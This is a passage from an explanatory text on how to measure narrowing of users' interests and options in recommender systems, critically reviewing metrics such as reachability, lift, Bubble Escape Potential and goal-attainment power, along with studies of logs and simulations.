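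Weighting goals by attention is convenient, but it can misrepresent what matters to someone. If Dana spends 80% of viewing time on football, 15% on the accordion and 5% on the election, the effective number of goals is 1.8. If Dana then divides 100 points among these goals by importance, giving 50 to the accordion, 30 to the election and 20 to football, the effective number becomes 2.8. A large gap between the two figures may be a warning, because it means Dana's time is going to something Dana cares less about.

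The effective number can also stay the same when someone replaces goals, for example by giving up two of three and taking up two others. The tester should therefore also count the new and abandoned goals in each period. A month without activity is weak evidence that someone has abandoned a goal, because many journeys last over a year. The tester could wait three months and then ask whether the person finished, gave up or continued elsewhere. Dana's interest in the election should end once the votes are in, so its end shouldn't be counted as narrowing.

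### Fifty videos, two ways

Suppose someone watches fifty cooking videos in a month for three goals: twenty to lower their blood pressure through diet, twenty to prepare for a job in a restaurant kitchen, and ten to learn their grandmother's dishes. Another person watches ten videos in each of five categories (languages, law, property, careers and travel), all for one goal, emigrating to Portugal.

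| | Effective number of categories | Effective number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty cooking videos | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Fifty videos for emigrating | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Measured by content, the cook would seem narrow and the emigrant broad. Google's clustering could easily make the same mistake, because it compares words. The cooking videos share many terms and might form one cluster, while a lesson on Portuguese verbs and a guide to mortgages share hardly any. A more capable language model might not help if it only names clusters that are already wrong. Asking the two people about their goals would correct both errors in a few minutes.

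The cases also show why a measure of goals cannot replace a measure of content. If the site stops showing the emigrant anything about law or property, the effective number of categories falls from 5 to 3. The person still has one goal, but it may have become harder to reach. (Which goals a person could attain, as opposed to which they pursue, needs a separate measure.)

### Where a count of goals can go wrong

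A tester could count the emigrant's move as one goal, or count learning Portuguese, getting a visa and finding a flat separately. The method also affects the count. From the same week of screenshots, Tempo's full program found an average of 4.9 strivings per person, a version without the twelve questions found 6.1, and a version that also skipped the intermediate levels found 6.6. Participants judged the shorter lists from the two versions with those levels to be more representative of their lives. In one of Fostiropoulos and colleagues' tests, the number of inferred interests fell from 109 to 49 when the model received 200 interactions at a time instead of 50. A tester who changed the program version or the number of interactions per batch between two measurements would find a change in breadth even if the users' goals had stayed the same.

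Near-duplicates cause a similar error. A model might list "LeBron James", "NBA Draft Picks" and "Lakers Trade Rumors" as three interests, and Fostiropoulos and colleagues avoid counting them three times by assigning each to one of 325 categories. That works for topics, but a fixed category such as "cooking" would merge the cook's three goals. A better test for goals is whether the person would keep one after giving up the other. Someone who cancelled the move to Portugal would stop reading about visas, so the visa is part of the move, but if they would continue the language lessons, learning the language is a separate goal. As with topics, the tester can also report the number at two levels, listing the parts of the move under the move itself.

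A platform's log also misses what people do towards their goals elsewhere. If Dana finds an accordion teacher and stops watching lessons, the goal looks abandoned in the log, even though Dana is more committed than before. Even a program that monitors the whole screen misses what people do away from it. Tempo's strivings leaned towards work at a computer, and participants said that relationships, health and other things away from the screen were central to their goals. A tester with only one platform's log should call the result the number of goals pursued on that platform.

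Recommenders also suggest goals. Wang and colleagues' program proposes three new interests for each one it finds in a person's history, and the platform then recommends videos to match. In a live test of over 30 days, the number of topics that users engaged with rose by 0.04%, and the number of users with several lasting topics rose by 0.03%. Wang and colleagues present these real but tiny increases as discoveries that became lasting interests, but the increases don't show that anyone gained a goal. A platform that suggests topics and then counts them as evidence of breadth can also improve its own score without helping anyone.

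The tester should record whether each goal first appeared in a search, in the person's own words or in a suggestion, and report the effective number of goals with and without the suggested ones. A goal is not worse because software suggested it, since many hobbies begin with a chance recommendation. Asking again a few months later would show which suggested goals people had adopted as their own. The measurement can also suggest goals. One Tempo participant said that a version of the program described them in terms they would never have used but should consider using in future. The tester therefore has to ask the open question before the person sees any inferred labels.

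Life changes can look like an effect of the recommender. A new baby or a final exam may reduce someone's goals to one for months. Zhao and colleagues' software observed one student only during spring break, and several of its conclusions described the student as they were that week. A longer record helps, and a comparison group helps more, because babies and exams should be about as common in both groups. The tester can check this by asking people about recent changes in their lives. None of the 2026 studies of inference followed the same people's goals long enough to show them changing, so nobody knows how well the software would detect an abandoned goal.

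A list of someone's goals may reveal that they plan to leave their job or their country before they have told anyone. Sapkota and colleagues warn that the finished list may be more sensitive than any screenshot used to make it, and recommend protecting it like a password. Tempo kept its files on participants' own computers and deleted images containing details such as card numbers, but it sent the remaining screenshots to a Google model for analysis. A tester who needs only the effective number and the counts of new and abandoned goals could compute them on the person's device and collect nothing else.

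Being watched also changes what people do. During the Tempo study, one participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. For a few participants, the awareness of being watched faded over the week, so a tester should let people get used to the software and discard the first days of data before measuring their baseline. Otherwise, participants may appear to lose goals when they are only returning to their normal habits.

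## Measuring what users could still reach

Dana's goals fell from three to one, but that count does not show whether Dana lost interest in the accordion or the site kept Dana from reaching accordion lessons. To find out, a tester has to ask what would happen if Dana tried to get the lessons back. A recommender confines a person if such attempts fail, whatever the person watches now. So someone who happily watches only football may not be confined. A varied home page does not rule out confinement either, because the user may be unable to change which topics appear on it.

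Researchers have proposed measures of this kind for single items, for categories and for goals.

### Which items a user can bring onto the list

Which items a user can reach depends on whether the site lets users change old ratings or only react to what is now on the list. Dean and colleagues use reachability to define two measures. A user's *recourse* is the share of unseen items that some permitted action would put on the next list. The *availability* of the catalogue is the share of items that at least one user can reach. Suppose Dana has not seen 800 of a site's 1,000 videos and could bring 600 of those onto the next list. Dana's recourse is 75%. If no user could bring up 50 of the 1,000 videos, availability is 95%.

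Neither figure depends on a prediction of what Dana will do, so nobody can attribute low recourse to Dana's taste for football.

An item can be unreachable even if nobody has blocked it. In the earlier example of matrix factorisation, a football clip had the numbers (0.8, 0.1) and an accordion lesson had (0.1, 0.9). Suppose a third video lies halfway between them, at (0.45, 0.5). For any viewer, its score is the average of the other two scores, so it can never beat both. If the site recommends one video at a time, nobody will get this one, however they rate the others. Dean and colleagues prove that a recommender of this kind can only show the items at the corners of the cloud formed by all the items' numbers (the vertices of its convex hull). Using more numbers per item creates more corners.

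Researchers used MovieLens data to test whether each of 10,681 films could be available to users who had seen fewer than 100 films. When the model represented each film with 16 numbers, about 60% of films passed. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% passed. These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers tried only one imaginary user per film, represented by the same numbers as the film. The films that failed tended to have fewer ratings and lower average ratings. If the system never recommends them, the feedback loop may keep them out of reach.

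A model with more numbers per film is harder to steer, though. To control it fully, a user must be able to change at least as many ratings as the model has numbers per film, and the rated films must differ enough from one another. Someone with 30 ratings could fully steer the 16-number model but not the 512-number one. In a test on 100 users, the small models gave more recourse to people with short histories, and the large models gave more to people with long histories. The test overstates absolute recourse because it covered only the 1,000 most-rated films and allowed fractional ratings.

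When users could only rate five new films, five random films gave them slightly more recourse than the five with the highest predicted ratings. Dean and colleagues also measure the *difficulty* of recourse by how far a user's ratings would have to differ from their existing ratings or, for new films, from the model's predictions. For example, Dana might have to give one star to several football videos despite enjoying them. Recourse was also less difficult with random films.

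### Maximum reachability and lift

Many recommenders include some randomness, so an item can be unlikely to appear but still reachable. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) therefore treats reachability as a probability rather than a yes-or-no property. An item's *maximum reachability* is the highest probability of being recommended that a user can give it through permitted actions. *Lift* is that probability divided by the item's probability of being recommended when the user makes no special effort.

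Suppose a site has 101 videos that Dana has not seen and recommends one at a time. It picks the video with the highest score 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 100 at random. If an accordion lesson doesn't have the highest score, the probability that the site recommends it is 0.1/100, or 0.001. The table shows what Dana could achieve, first with this amount of randomness and then with more.

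| Share of random picks | Probability now | Best probability if Dana can raise the lesson to the top | Lift | Best probability if Dana can't | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.9 | 900 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 | 1 |

When Dana cannot raise the lesson to the top, more randomness makes it five times as likely to appear but gives Dana no more influence over it. Maximum reachability measures access, whether it comes from control or luck, while lift measures only control. Lift can mislead when the starting probability is tiny. Going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a lift of 1,000, but Dana would still almost never see the lesson. A tester should report both measures.

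Curmei and colleagues found the same tension in film recommendations. More randomness increased the number of films with a better chance of being recommended than a purely random pick would give them, but it reduced lift and the number of films with a maximum reachability above 5%.

In one type of model, which scores a film by the user's ratings of similar films, lift depended heavily on which actions users could take. Rating the next films on the list gave them little lift, because those films were similar to one another and could affect only the scores of films like them. Editing old ratings or rating randomly chosen films gave much more. A site that lets people respond only to what it already shows may therefore give them less control than one that lets them edit their history.

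The same model had a bias towards popular films that users could not undo. The correlation between a film's average rating and its average chance of being recommended was 0.95 by default and 0.94 when users did everything they could to get each film recommended. With matrix factorisation, users' efforts lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.57. Testing only the default lists would have shown that both systems were biased, but not that users could correct much of the bias in one of them.

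Making every item reachable need not make predictions worse, as Curmei and colleagues prove. They give every item one extra number, chosen so that all the items' lists of numbers have the same length as vectors, and give every user a zero in that position. The predictions stay the same because the extra number is multiplied by zero. But the items now lie on a sphere, where every point is a corner. The halfway video's extra number is 0.61, compared with 0.41 for the football clip and 0 for the accordion lesson, so it can come first once a viewer's new ratings raise the viewer's own number in that position. The proof assumes that users can rate enough varied items and give ratings of any size, which no five-star scale allows, so it doesn't show that a company could have both accuracy and reachability without drawbacks.

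### Following a user over several steps

These measures cover a single round, but a user may need a week of deliberate choices to get out of a narrow feed. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends maximum reachability to several steps. In *future-k reachability*, the user chooses how to rate each of the next k recommendations, and each rating can change what comes next. In *past-k reachability*, the tester asks what the system would recommend now if the user had given different ratings to the items they saw over the last k steps.

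For Dana, the future version measures whether it is still possible to get away from the football videos, and the past version measures whether Dana could have avoided them. Sharma and colleagues argue that a narrow page doesn't violate the user's agency if different past ratings would have made it varied. That conclusion seems hasty, because Dana had no way of knowing what watching three football reels on a tired evening would lead to. Researchers can use the past version to show that Dana's behaviour affected the page, but not that Dana chose the result.

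In the paper's tests on MovieLens, users could reach more in five steps than in one. With edits to the past five ratings, a recommender with little randomness often gave lifts of about 1,000. With much more randomness, most lifts were barely above 1 and the best were around 10. The paper concludes that randomness increases users' control over their own recommendations, but these figures suggest the opposite. Matrix factorisation gave users more reach than a recurrent neural network, which takes the order of a person's history into account.

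Sharma and colleagues also measure *instability*, how much one user could change another's recommendations by changing their own ratings. The recurrent network had lower instability. A system that users can easily steer for themselves may therefore also be easy for strangers to steer, which a tester who reports only reachability would miss.

An outside tester usually cannot inspect the model, but can still estimate reachability if the system accepts altered ratings and returns probabilities. The tester changes the ratings slightly, checks whether the target item becomes more likely, and continues in whichever direction raises its probability. In the experiments, this method found lifts above 1, but smaller ones than a search with full access to the model. If the search fails to find ratings that make the item reachable, such ratings may still exist.

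### Bubble Escape Potential

Feng and colleagues propose Bubble Escape Potential as an alternative to plain diversity scores. It compares what a recommender shows people who try to broaden their viewing with what it shows people who don't.

They use a language model to simulate the same 200 users twice. In one run, the instructions tell users to watch a few films that do not match their tastes, along with some that do. In the other, users rely heavily on the recommender and start with its top suggestions. Each run lasts eight rounds, and the recommender retrains on the users' choices every round. The score for round t is

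BEPₜ = (sum of categories shown to each exploring user) / (sum of categories shown to each passive user),

and the final score is the average over all eight rounds. If exploring users see 12 genres each and passive users see 10, the score is 1.2. A lower score means that exploring does less to widen what the system shows, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a more severe filter bubble.

On MovieLens data, random recommendations scored 1.35. TiCoSeRec, an accurate model that learns from the order in which people watch films, scored 1.24. With milder instructions for both groups, the scores were 1.20 and 1.05. Across several recommenders, the more accurate ones tended to score lower. Feng and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction conflicts with freedom from bubbles.

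The score for random recommendations casts doubt on this. A random recommender ignores what users do, so if both groups get equally long lists, they should see the same number of genres on average, and the score should be 1. Something other than the recommender's response to exploration must have raised it to 1.35.

The likely cause is that exploring users view more pages. Feng and colleagues gave them the highest activity setting and passive users the lowest. The simulation delivers recommendations page by page, and the score counts distinct categories without adjusting for the number of films. They do not mention keeping the lists equally long. To see how large the effect could be, suppose there are 18 equally common genres and each film has one. Someone who sees 20 random films will see 12.3 genres on average, and someone who sees 12 will see 8.9. The ratio is 1.37, close to the reported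 score, even though this example has no filter bubble to escape.

Dividing other scores by 1.35 would not correct for this, because the effect of volume differs between recommenders. Extra pages add many new genres to a random list but few to a concentrated one. The gap between 1.35 and 1.24 might therefore come partly or wholly from how concentrated the lists are, which an ordinary diversity score would also detect.

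Feng and colleagues also replaced part of each recommendation list with random films. The score fell slightly as the random share rose, reaching its lowest point at about 30%. It returned to its original level near 70% and exceeded it at 80–90%. The researchers suggest that a little randomness may unintentionally strengthen personalisation.

But a ratio can fall while everybody sees more. Suppose passive users see 6 genres and exploring users see 8, for a score of 1.33. If random films add two new genres to every list, the numbers become 8 and 10, and the score falls to 1.25, even though exploring users still see two more genres than passive ones. The result is a good reason not to assume that random films will improve this score, but it doesn't show that they narrow what people see.

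Comparing users who try to explore with users who don't is still useful, and the measure is fairly easy to repair. Testers should show both groups the same number of items in each round, and check that a random recommender scores about 1 before trusting the other scores. They should report the number of categories for each group as well as the ratio. It would also help to give the exploring users a target, such as accordion lessons, and record how often they get it, because someone who wants accordion lessons gains little from seeing three more film genres.

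### Goal-attainment power

A person who can bring up an accordion lesson may still be unable to learn the accordion. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a paper on AI systems meant to preserve people's power over their own lives, defines a measure that covers whether people can achieve such goals. A person's *goal-attainment capability* is the discounted probability that they would attain a given goal if they pursued it. It is 1 if they have already attained the goal. Otherwise it is the average capability at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. For example, Dana might have a 60% chance of being able to play a first tune after exactly ten weeks, and no chance before or after. If γ is 0.99 per week, Dana's capability for that goal is 0.6 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.54.

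The person's *power* combines these capabilities over all the goals they might have:

I = log₂ Σ Cᵍ^ζ,

where Cᵍ is the capability for goal g and the exponent ζ (zeta) is above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that exponent, the formula gives these results.

| Goals and capabilities | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Eight goals, all sure | 8 | 3 |
| Two sure, six at 0.1 | 2.06 | 1.04 |
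| Two at 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| One at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.29 |

The sum is in effect the number of goals the person could attain. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which sets out an earlier version of this measure, similarly describes it as the effective number of goals a person can achieve given their information and mental limits. In the second row, six of the eight goals are still possible but together add only 0.06 to the sum. Someone in that position has lost nearly all the practical benefit of having eight goals, although a count of possible goals would still be eight.

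Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms. The labels of the goals must not matter, and power must rise continuously with each capability. If a capability is the same in two situations, its level must not affect which situation gives more power. Adding an unattainable goal must change nothing. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which requires ζ to be above 1. Discounting all capabilities equally must not change which of two situations gives more power, which leads to the exponent. Finally, power over two unrelated areas must add up, which leads to the logarithm. For example, someone with four goals they are certain to reach if they try on a music service, and two on a news site, has 2 + 1 = 3 bits of power, because there are eight combinations.

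The axioms don't determine ζ. The main argument for setting it to 2 is symmetry. If a person can bring about any of eight outcomes, their power is 3 bits. If chance alone decides among the eight, ζ = 2 gives −3 bits, so complete control and pure chance are equally far from zero.

The axiom about moving capability is questionable in a test for narrowing. In the last two rows of the table, someone goes from a fair chance at two goals to a good chance at one and a poor chance at the other. Power rises by 0.71 bits, even though the person is more confined to a single goal. Reliability is valuable, and the axiom may suit an assistant that has to choose what to help with. But a recommender could score well by making football even easier to find while the accordion becomes unreachable, so a tester should also report the capability for each goal.

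### Power and empowerment

The measure is a response to an older one called *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions could carry about what happens next. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. Because it needs no list of goals, it is easier to define, but it also counts every kind of influence, whether or not the person wants it.

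A person can have high empowerment without being able to attain any of their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. One interface blocks the goals but gives the person seven switches unrelated to them. Their empowerment is 9 bits, but every capability is zero. Another interface freezes the switches and lets them attain whichever goal they choose, yet their empowerment is only 3.7 bits. A video site could similarly give users high empowerment by offering many themes, layouts and football playlists, even if nothing they did would bring up an accordion lesson.

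Heitzig and Potham prove that power is at least as large as empowerment when a person makes a single choice without errors, each possible result is a goal, and ζ is 1. The relation can fail when people make mistakes, which only power takes into account. Suppose someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. With 19 options, the effective number of goals they can attain is 5.3. With 100 options, it falls to 2.8 because they now pick wrongly most of the time, yet empowerment would be higher. A large catalogue is therefore weak evidence that a site's users have many options in practice.

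### Drawing up the list of goals and estimating power

Power depends heavily on how the tester divides up the goals. Suppose Dana can certainly wind down with football but has a capability of only 0.1 each for the accordion and for following the election. The sum is 1.02, which gives a power of 0.03 bits. If the tester splits football into the highlights of six clubs, all easy to find, the sum becomes 6.02 and power rises to 2.59 bits, although nothing has changed for Dana.

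Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But someone still has to decide how finely to describe the world, and a description with six kinds of football would favour football again. For a recommender, it seems better to take the goals from what people say they want, apply the rule of asking whether someone would keep one goal after giving up another, and fix the list before measuring. The list should also include goals that users have abandoned, or the measure would miss the losses it is supposed to detect.

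Nobody has yet estimated power for a real recommender, and Heitzig and Potham leave methods for large systems to a later paper. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues come closest to a method. Their two figures are how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many of the N listed goals the average session satisfies, intended or not. A tester could estimate both from logs, given labels for what people were trying to do. Dividing the second figure by N gives the success rate expected by chance. If people attain their goal in 60% of sessions, and the average session satisfies 1.2 of eight goals, the chance rate is 15%, so pursuing a goal makes people much more likely to attain it.

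The two success rates give a lower bound on *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about people's goals from what happens to them. In this example it is at least 0.77 of a possible 3 bits. This is not a lower bound on power, because outcomes can reveal people's goals without fulfilling them. If a site showed football to everyone who wanted the accordion, and the accordion to everyone who wanted football, an observer could infer everyone's goal perfectly, but nobody would attain theirs. The success rates are therefore more useful to a tester than the bound. However, they cover only goals that people are still pursuing. If everyone has given up on learning an instrument through the site, the logs contain no failed attempts to count.

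A more direct proposal is to ask volunteers to pursue particular goals on the site, and to record how many succeed. This would be slow for goals that take months, but it could work for intermediate steps, such as finding a course that suits a beginner or getting the next lesson without searching again.

### What each measure leaves out

| | What the tester needs | Effort | Awareness | What the person wants |
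|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability and lift | The model, or answers to altered histories | Ignored by the maximum, but the difficulty of recourse includes it | Assumes that users know the best actions | Treats all items alike |
| Bubble Escape Potential | A recommender to retrain, simulated users and categories | Fixed by the instructions | Assumes that users know to explore | Treats all categories alike |
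| Goal-attainment power | A list of goals, and a model of how people pursue them and how the site responds | Included if the model of behaviour includes it | Included if the model of behaviour includes it | Covers possible goals, but gives them all equal weight |

Reachability is the most developed of the three and the easiest to interpret when it is low. If even the best possible actions wouldn't bring back the accordion lessons, Dana has no way to get them through the recommendations. We can conclude much less from high reachability. The best actions might be ones Dana would never think of, such as rating five football videos low and an obscure film about sea shanties high. And even if 600 videos are within reach, there may be no usable second lesson among them.

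A tester can close part of this gap by asking users what they would do to change their home page, then running those actions on a copy of the system. The difference between the result and maximum reachability shows how much control users have in theory but are unlikely to use. The tester can also count the actions needed to reach an item, and include only items that would serve a goal the user has named. For Dana, the test might show that the lessons come back after four evenings of watching only accordion videos, but that Dana would have tried only the "not interested" button, which did not work.

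## Looking for narrowing in usage records and simulations

Dana's site keeps logs of what it showed people and what they did next. With a year of logs, a tester can check whether people's home pages or viewing narrowed, without changing the site or recruiting anyone. But logs don't record what people would have watched without recommendations, so the tester has to estimate that with a comparison group or a simulation.

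### Setting up a study of logs

A study of logs should follow the same people throughout, for example everyone who watched at least 50 videos in each of twelve months. The tester samples the same number of videos per person each month, computes the effective number of topics in each sample, and calculates how much that number changed for each person over the year. The tester then averages these changes across people.

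Researchers need to calculate exposure separately, because people ignore much of what a site shows them. In the TikTok records used in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, the app recommended videos from about 52 clusters of similar content each day, but users spent about half of their watch time on their top five clusters.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared exposure and clicks in six months of records from a news app. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy of the clicked articles was 0.288 lower than that of the recommended ones. Because people received far more recommendations than they clicked, Park also compared each person's clicks with a random sample of the same number of their recommendations. The gap was then only 0.032 among people with at least five clicks and 0.010 among those with at least ten. Clicks were still more concentrated as measured by the sum of squared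 shares, which was 0.082 higher than for the samples. Even this difference may overstate how selective readers are, because the sampled recommendations could come from any day in the six months, while a person's clicks may fall on a few days when one story dominated the news.

The tester should also separate consumption by how people reached each item. Of the clicks that Park could check, 11% were on articles in that day's personalised list, compared with the 9% expected if lists were drawn at random from everything the app recommended that day. Nearly two-thirds of all clicks came from headline sections. If reading in this app narrowed, the personalised list would probably not be the main cause. *Yambda-5B* (2025), a dataset from the streaming service Yandex Music, marks each play as recommended or organic (found by the listener independently). Recommendations account for 49% of its 4.65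 billion plays. If organic listening narrows as much as recommended listening, the recommender is less likely to be the direct cause, although earlier recommendations may have influenced what people look for.

The comparison group could be people who turned personalisation off or who rarely use recommendations. Because they chose to do so, they may already differ from other users, so the tester should match the two groups on account age, activity and earlier breadth, then compare how much each group's breadth changed. Matching can't account for traits that the logs don't record, such as curiosity.

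### False trends

Between 2007 and 2014, comments on Reddit got shorter on average. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, grouped users by the year they joined and found that comments in every group got longer over time, after an initial drop. The average fell because later joiners wrote shorter comments and became more numerous. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in a whole population reverses within each group. In the same way, the average breadth of what people view can fall even as it rises within each group.

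| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Joined last year | 900 people, 6.0 topics each | 600 people, 6.3 topics each |
| Joined this year | 100 people, 3.0 topics each | 1,400 people, 3.5 topics each |
| Everyone | 5.7 topics each | 4.3 topics each |

The site's average falls by about a quarter, although the average rises in both groups. The rise among last year's joiners may also be misleading. If the 300 people who left averaged 5.4 topics in January, the 600 who stayed already averaged 6.3 then and have not changed since.

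Dropouts can hide narrowing because people with narrow tastes seem more likely to leave. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) followed subscribers for a year. Among the least active, specialists left at a rate 30 percentage points above the average for all subscribers, compared with 5 points for generalists. Following only the people who stay removes the false trend that departures create, but it also excludes anyone whom the recommender drove away. A study that does this should also report how broad the leavers' viewing was in their last full window. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) presents a model in which the mix of users settles only when arrivals of each type balance departures. A site's averages may therefore keep drifting long after a change that affects who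 stays.

Grouping users by join date does not always prevent misleading trends. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) describes some that appear within a session because long and short sessions differ. A tester who studies single evenings should compare sessions of similar length.

Account age causes a different problem. A new account usually starts with a broad page because the site has no data on its owner, and the page narrows as the site collects data, as it did for the automated agents in *PersonaAct*. A study that starts on people's first day will record this early narrowing even if it stops after a week. The tester can leave out each account's first months. Comparing accounts of the same age in different years may then show whether the system has changed, although people who joined in different years may also differ.

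Changes in the catalogue can also make pages narrower. During a World Cup, a site may add so many football videos that even a random page becomes narrower. To check for this, the tester can draw random pages from the videos available each month and compute the same index. If random pages lose a tenth of their breadth and people's pages lose three tenths, only the difference of two tenths needs another explanation.

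Splitting people by their starting breadth can also mislead. Godinot and Tarissan found that adding recommendations to people's listening mostly broadened it for those who had listened to little or to a narrow range. In real logs, the narrowest listeners would tend to look broader later even without recommendations, because some of them had an unusually narrow month. On Spotify, listeners' diversity scores in consecutive months had a correlation of 0.72. People whose scores were two standard deviations from the average in one month would therefore be about 1.4 from it in the next, on average. Testers can avoid this error by grouping people by one period and measuring change from a later one.

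### People who followed recommendations on MovieLens

The best-known study of this kind (Nguyen, 2014) is now mainly of historical interest, because it used ratings from a film site that ran an older type of recommender. The researchers removed each user's first 15 ratings, which were for films the site had picked to learn new users' tastes. They also removed ratings from the next three months, when users might still be rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used tags from users to measure how similar the films in each block were.

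The films that MovieLens recommended became slightly more similar over time, and so did the films that people rated. Users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks narrowed less than users who had never taken any. Nguyen suggests that tastes narrow naturally as they develop, and that recommendations can slow this.

Selection could produce the same contrast. Suppose recommendations have no effect, and half of users are curious and lose 0.2 topics over the period, while the other half are settled and lose 1.0. If 70% of the curious users follow recommendations but only 30% of the settled ones do, the followers lose 0.44 topics on average and the rest lose 0.76. People do differ in how much they explore. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) combined listening records from the streaming service Deezer with a survey, and found that people who said they were more interested in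 unfamiliar music discovered more of it.

The grouping also depended on people's entire history, including the period in which the researchers measured narrowing. Someone who followed recommendations at first, found them too narrow and stopped could end up in neither group. The followers would then mostly be people whose recommendations had kept working well. Grouping people by their first few blocks and measuring change in the later ones would have avoided this problem, though not the difference in curiosity.

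*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports a less favourable result from a study of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where shoppers who followed recommendations formed increasingly strong clusters in what they clicked. This need not conflict with the MovieLens result, because clustering concerns how much shoppers resemble one another. Taobao's shoppers also chose whether to follow recommendations, so selection could explain this result too.

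### Organic and recommended listening on Spotify

Anderson and colleagues had far more data, about 70 billion plays by over 100 million subscribers in the first 28 days of July 2019. They used 28-day windows so that each weekday appeared equally often. For each listener, they computed one diversity score for organic listening, such as searches and the listener's own playlists, and another for what they call programmed listening. Organic listening was more diverse for nearly everyone.

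This doesn't show that recommendations narrowed anyone's taste. Programmed listening included curators' playlists and radio stations generated from a single song, which are meant to resemble it. Anderson and colleagues also point out that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and explore on their own when they want variety.

They then compared July 2018 with July 2019. Listeners who had become more diverse had moved away from programmed listening, mostly towards their own collections and playlists. This is partly arithmetic, since organic listening is more varied and a listener who does more of it will usually score as more diverse, even if neither kind of listening has changed. The score in this comparison was also a rank among people who played a similar number of songs, so if recommendations had narrowed everyone's listening equally, nobody's rank would have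 moved. The study is therefore good evidence of who changed relative to others, but it can't show whether listeners as a whole are narrowing.

Anderson and colleagues say they don't know whether recommendations caused the difference. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* nevertheless summarises their study as finding that personalised recommendations lead to greater individual diversity, which is nearly the opposite of the association they report.

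### A simulated decline without a recommender

A simulation can run the same users with and without recommendations, which is impossible with usage logs. Barlacchi and colleagues started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They trained and tested eight recommenders on the first six months of each dataset, then simulated 24 monthly rounds. For each purchase or play, a simulated user picked from a list of 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose unaided. Each simulated user made as many choices per day as the real person had. They tried adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran every combination five times.

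The largest effect highlighted in the study was a drop in collective diversity. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient of Amazon purchases after 24 rounds was 0.71 if users ignored recommendations and 0.95 if they always followed them. The overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, how often users followed recommendations made much less difference to the collective Gini coefficient.

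The feedback loop may not be the main cause of the jump from 0.71 to 0.95. In the accuracy test before the simulation, SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7% of the Amazon items, or about 25 of 1,448. The three models with the steepest increases, including SpectralCF, had the lowest coverage of the eight. Users who followed their recommendations probably had few items to choose from even in the first round.

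Individuals tended to spread their consumption more evenly at higher adoption rates, especially on Last.fm. With SpectralCF, though, Last.fm users mostly spread their plays more evenly over music they already knew. At every adoption rate, each person's consumption became less even over the 24 rounds. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gains in individual diversity are illusory and that the feedback loop progressively narrows what people consume.

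But the curve rises in much the same way at an adoption rate of 0, where nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommender can't explain the trend over time. The rule that steers unaided choices towards old favourites is a more likely cause.

The measure probably adds to the trend, because it covers a person's whole history up to each round instead of periods of equal length. Suppose someone plays 10 songs once each every month: the same five favourites and five new ones. After one month, all 10 songs have one play and the Gini coefficient is 0. After 24 months, the favourites have 24 plays each and 120 other songs have one, so the coefficient is 0.46. The person's listening has narrowed a lot by this measure, although every month was as varied as the one before.

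The comparison between adoption rates is better evidence about the recommender because it has a baseline and holds the number of purchases or plays constant. But that baseline is an invented rule for how people choose without recommendations.

### Narrowing inside item codes

Yang and colleagues looked for narrowing inside generative recommenders, which produce a short code for the next item, one symbol at a time, instead of scoring every item. The first symbol tends to select a broad region of the catalogue and later symbols specify the item more precisely, roughly as in a postcode. If the system uses fewer and fewer first symbols, whole regions may disappear from its recommendations.

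The simulation had about 4,900 buyers of office products and 19,400 buyers of toys. Each was a language model with a profile based on a real customer's purchases. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender showed every buyer five products, the buyer picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices.

With a generative recommender called TIGER, the entropy of the first symbol fell by 54% for office products, that of the second by 40% and that of the third by 13%. The ten most common first symbols accounted for 27% of recommendations at the start and 87% at the end. The recommendations still varied in their details but came from far fewer regions. With a newer system called OneRec, the falls were smaller overall and more even, at 18%, 19% and 13%. Larger versions of OneRec also kept more symbols in use. In the last round on toys, the largest version used 233 of the 256 possible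 third symbols and the smallest used 70.

Some of these results concern collective diversity, not individual diversity. Yang and colleagues define the entropy of the codes as an average over users' lists, but a list of five products can have an entropy of at most 2.3 bits, and some of the values they report are above 7, so those values must come from pooling everyone's lists. The software learns the codes from data, so losing a code doesn't necessarily mean losing a topic that anyone would miss.

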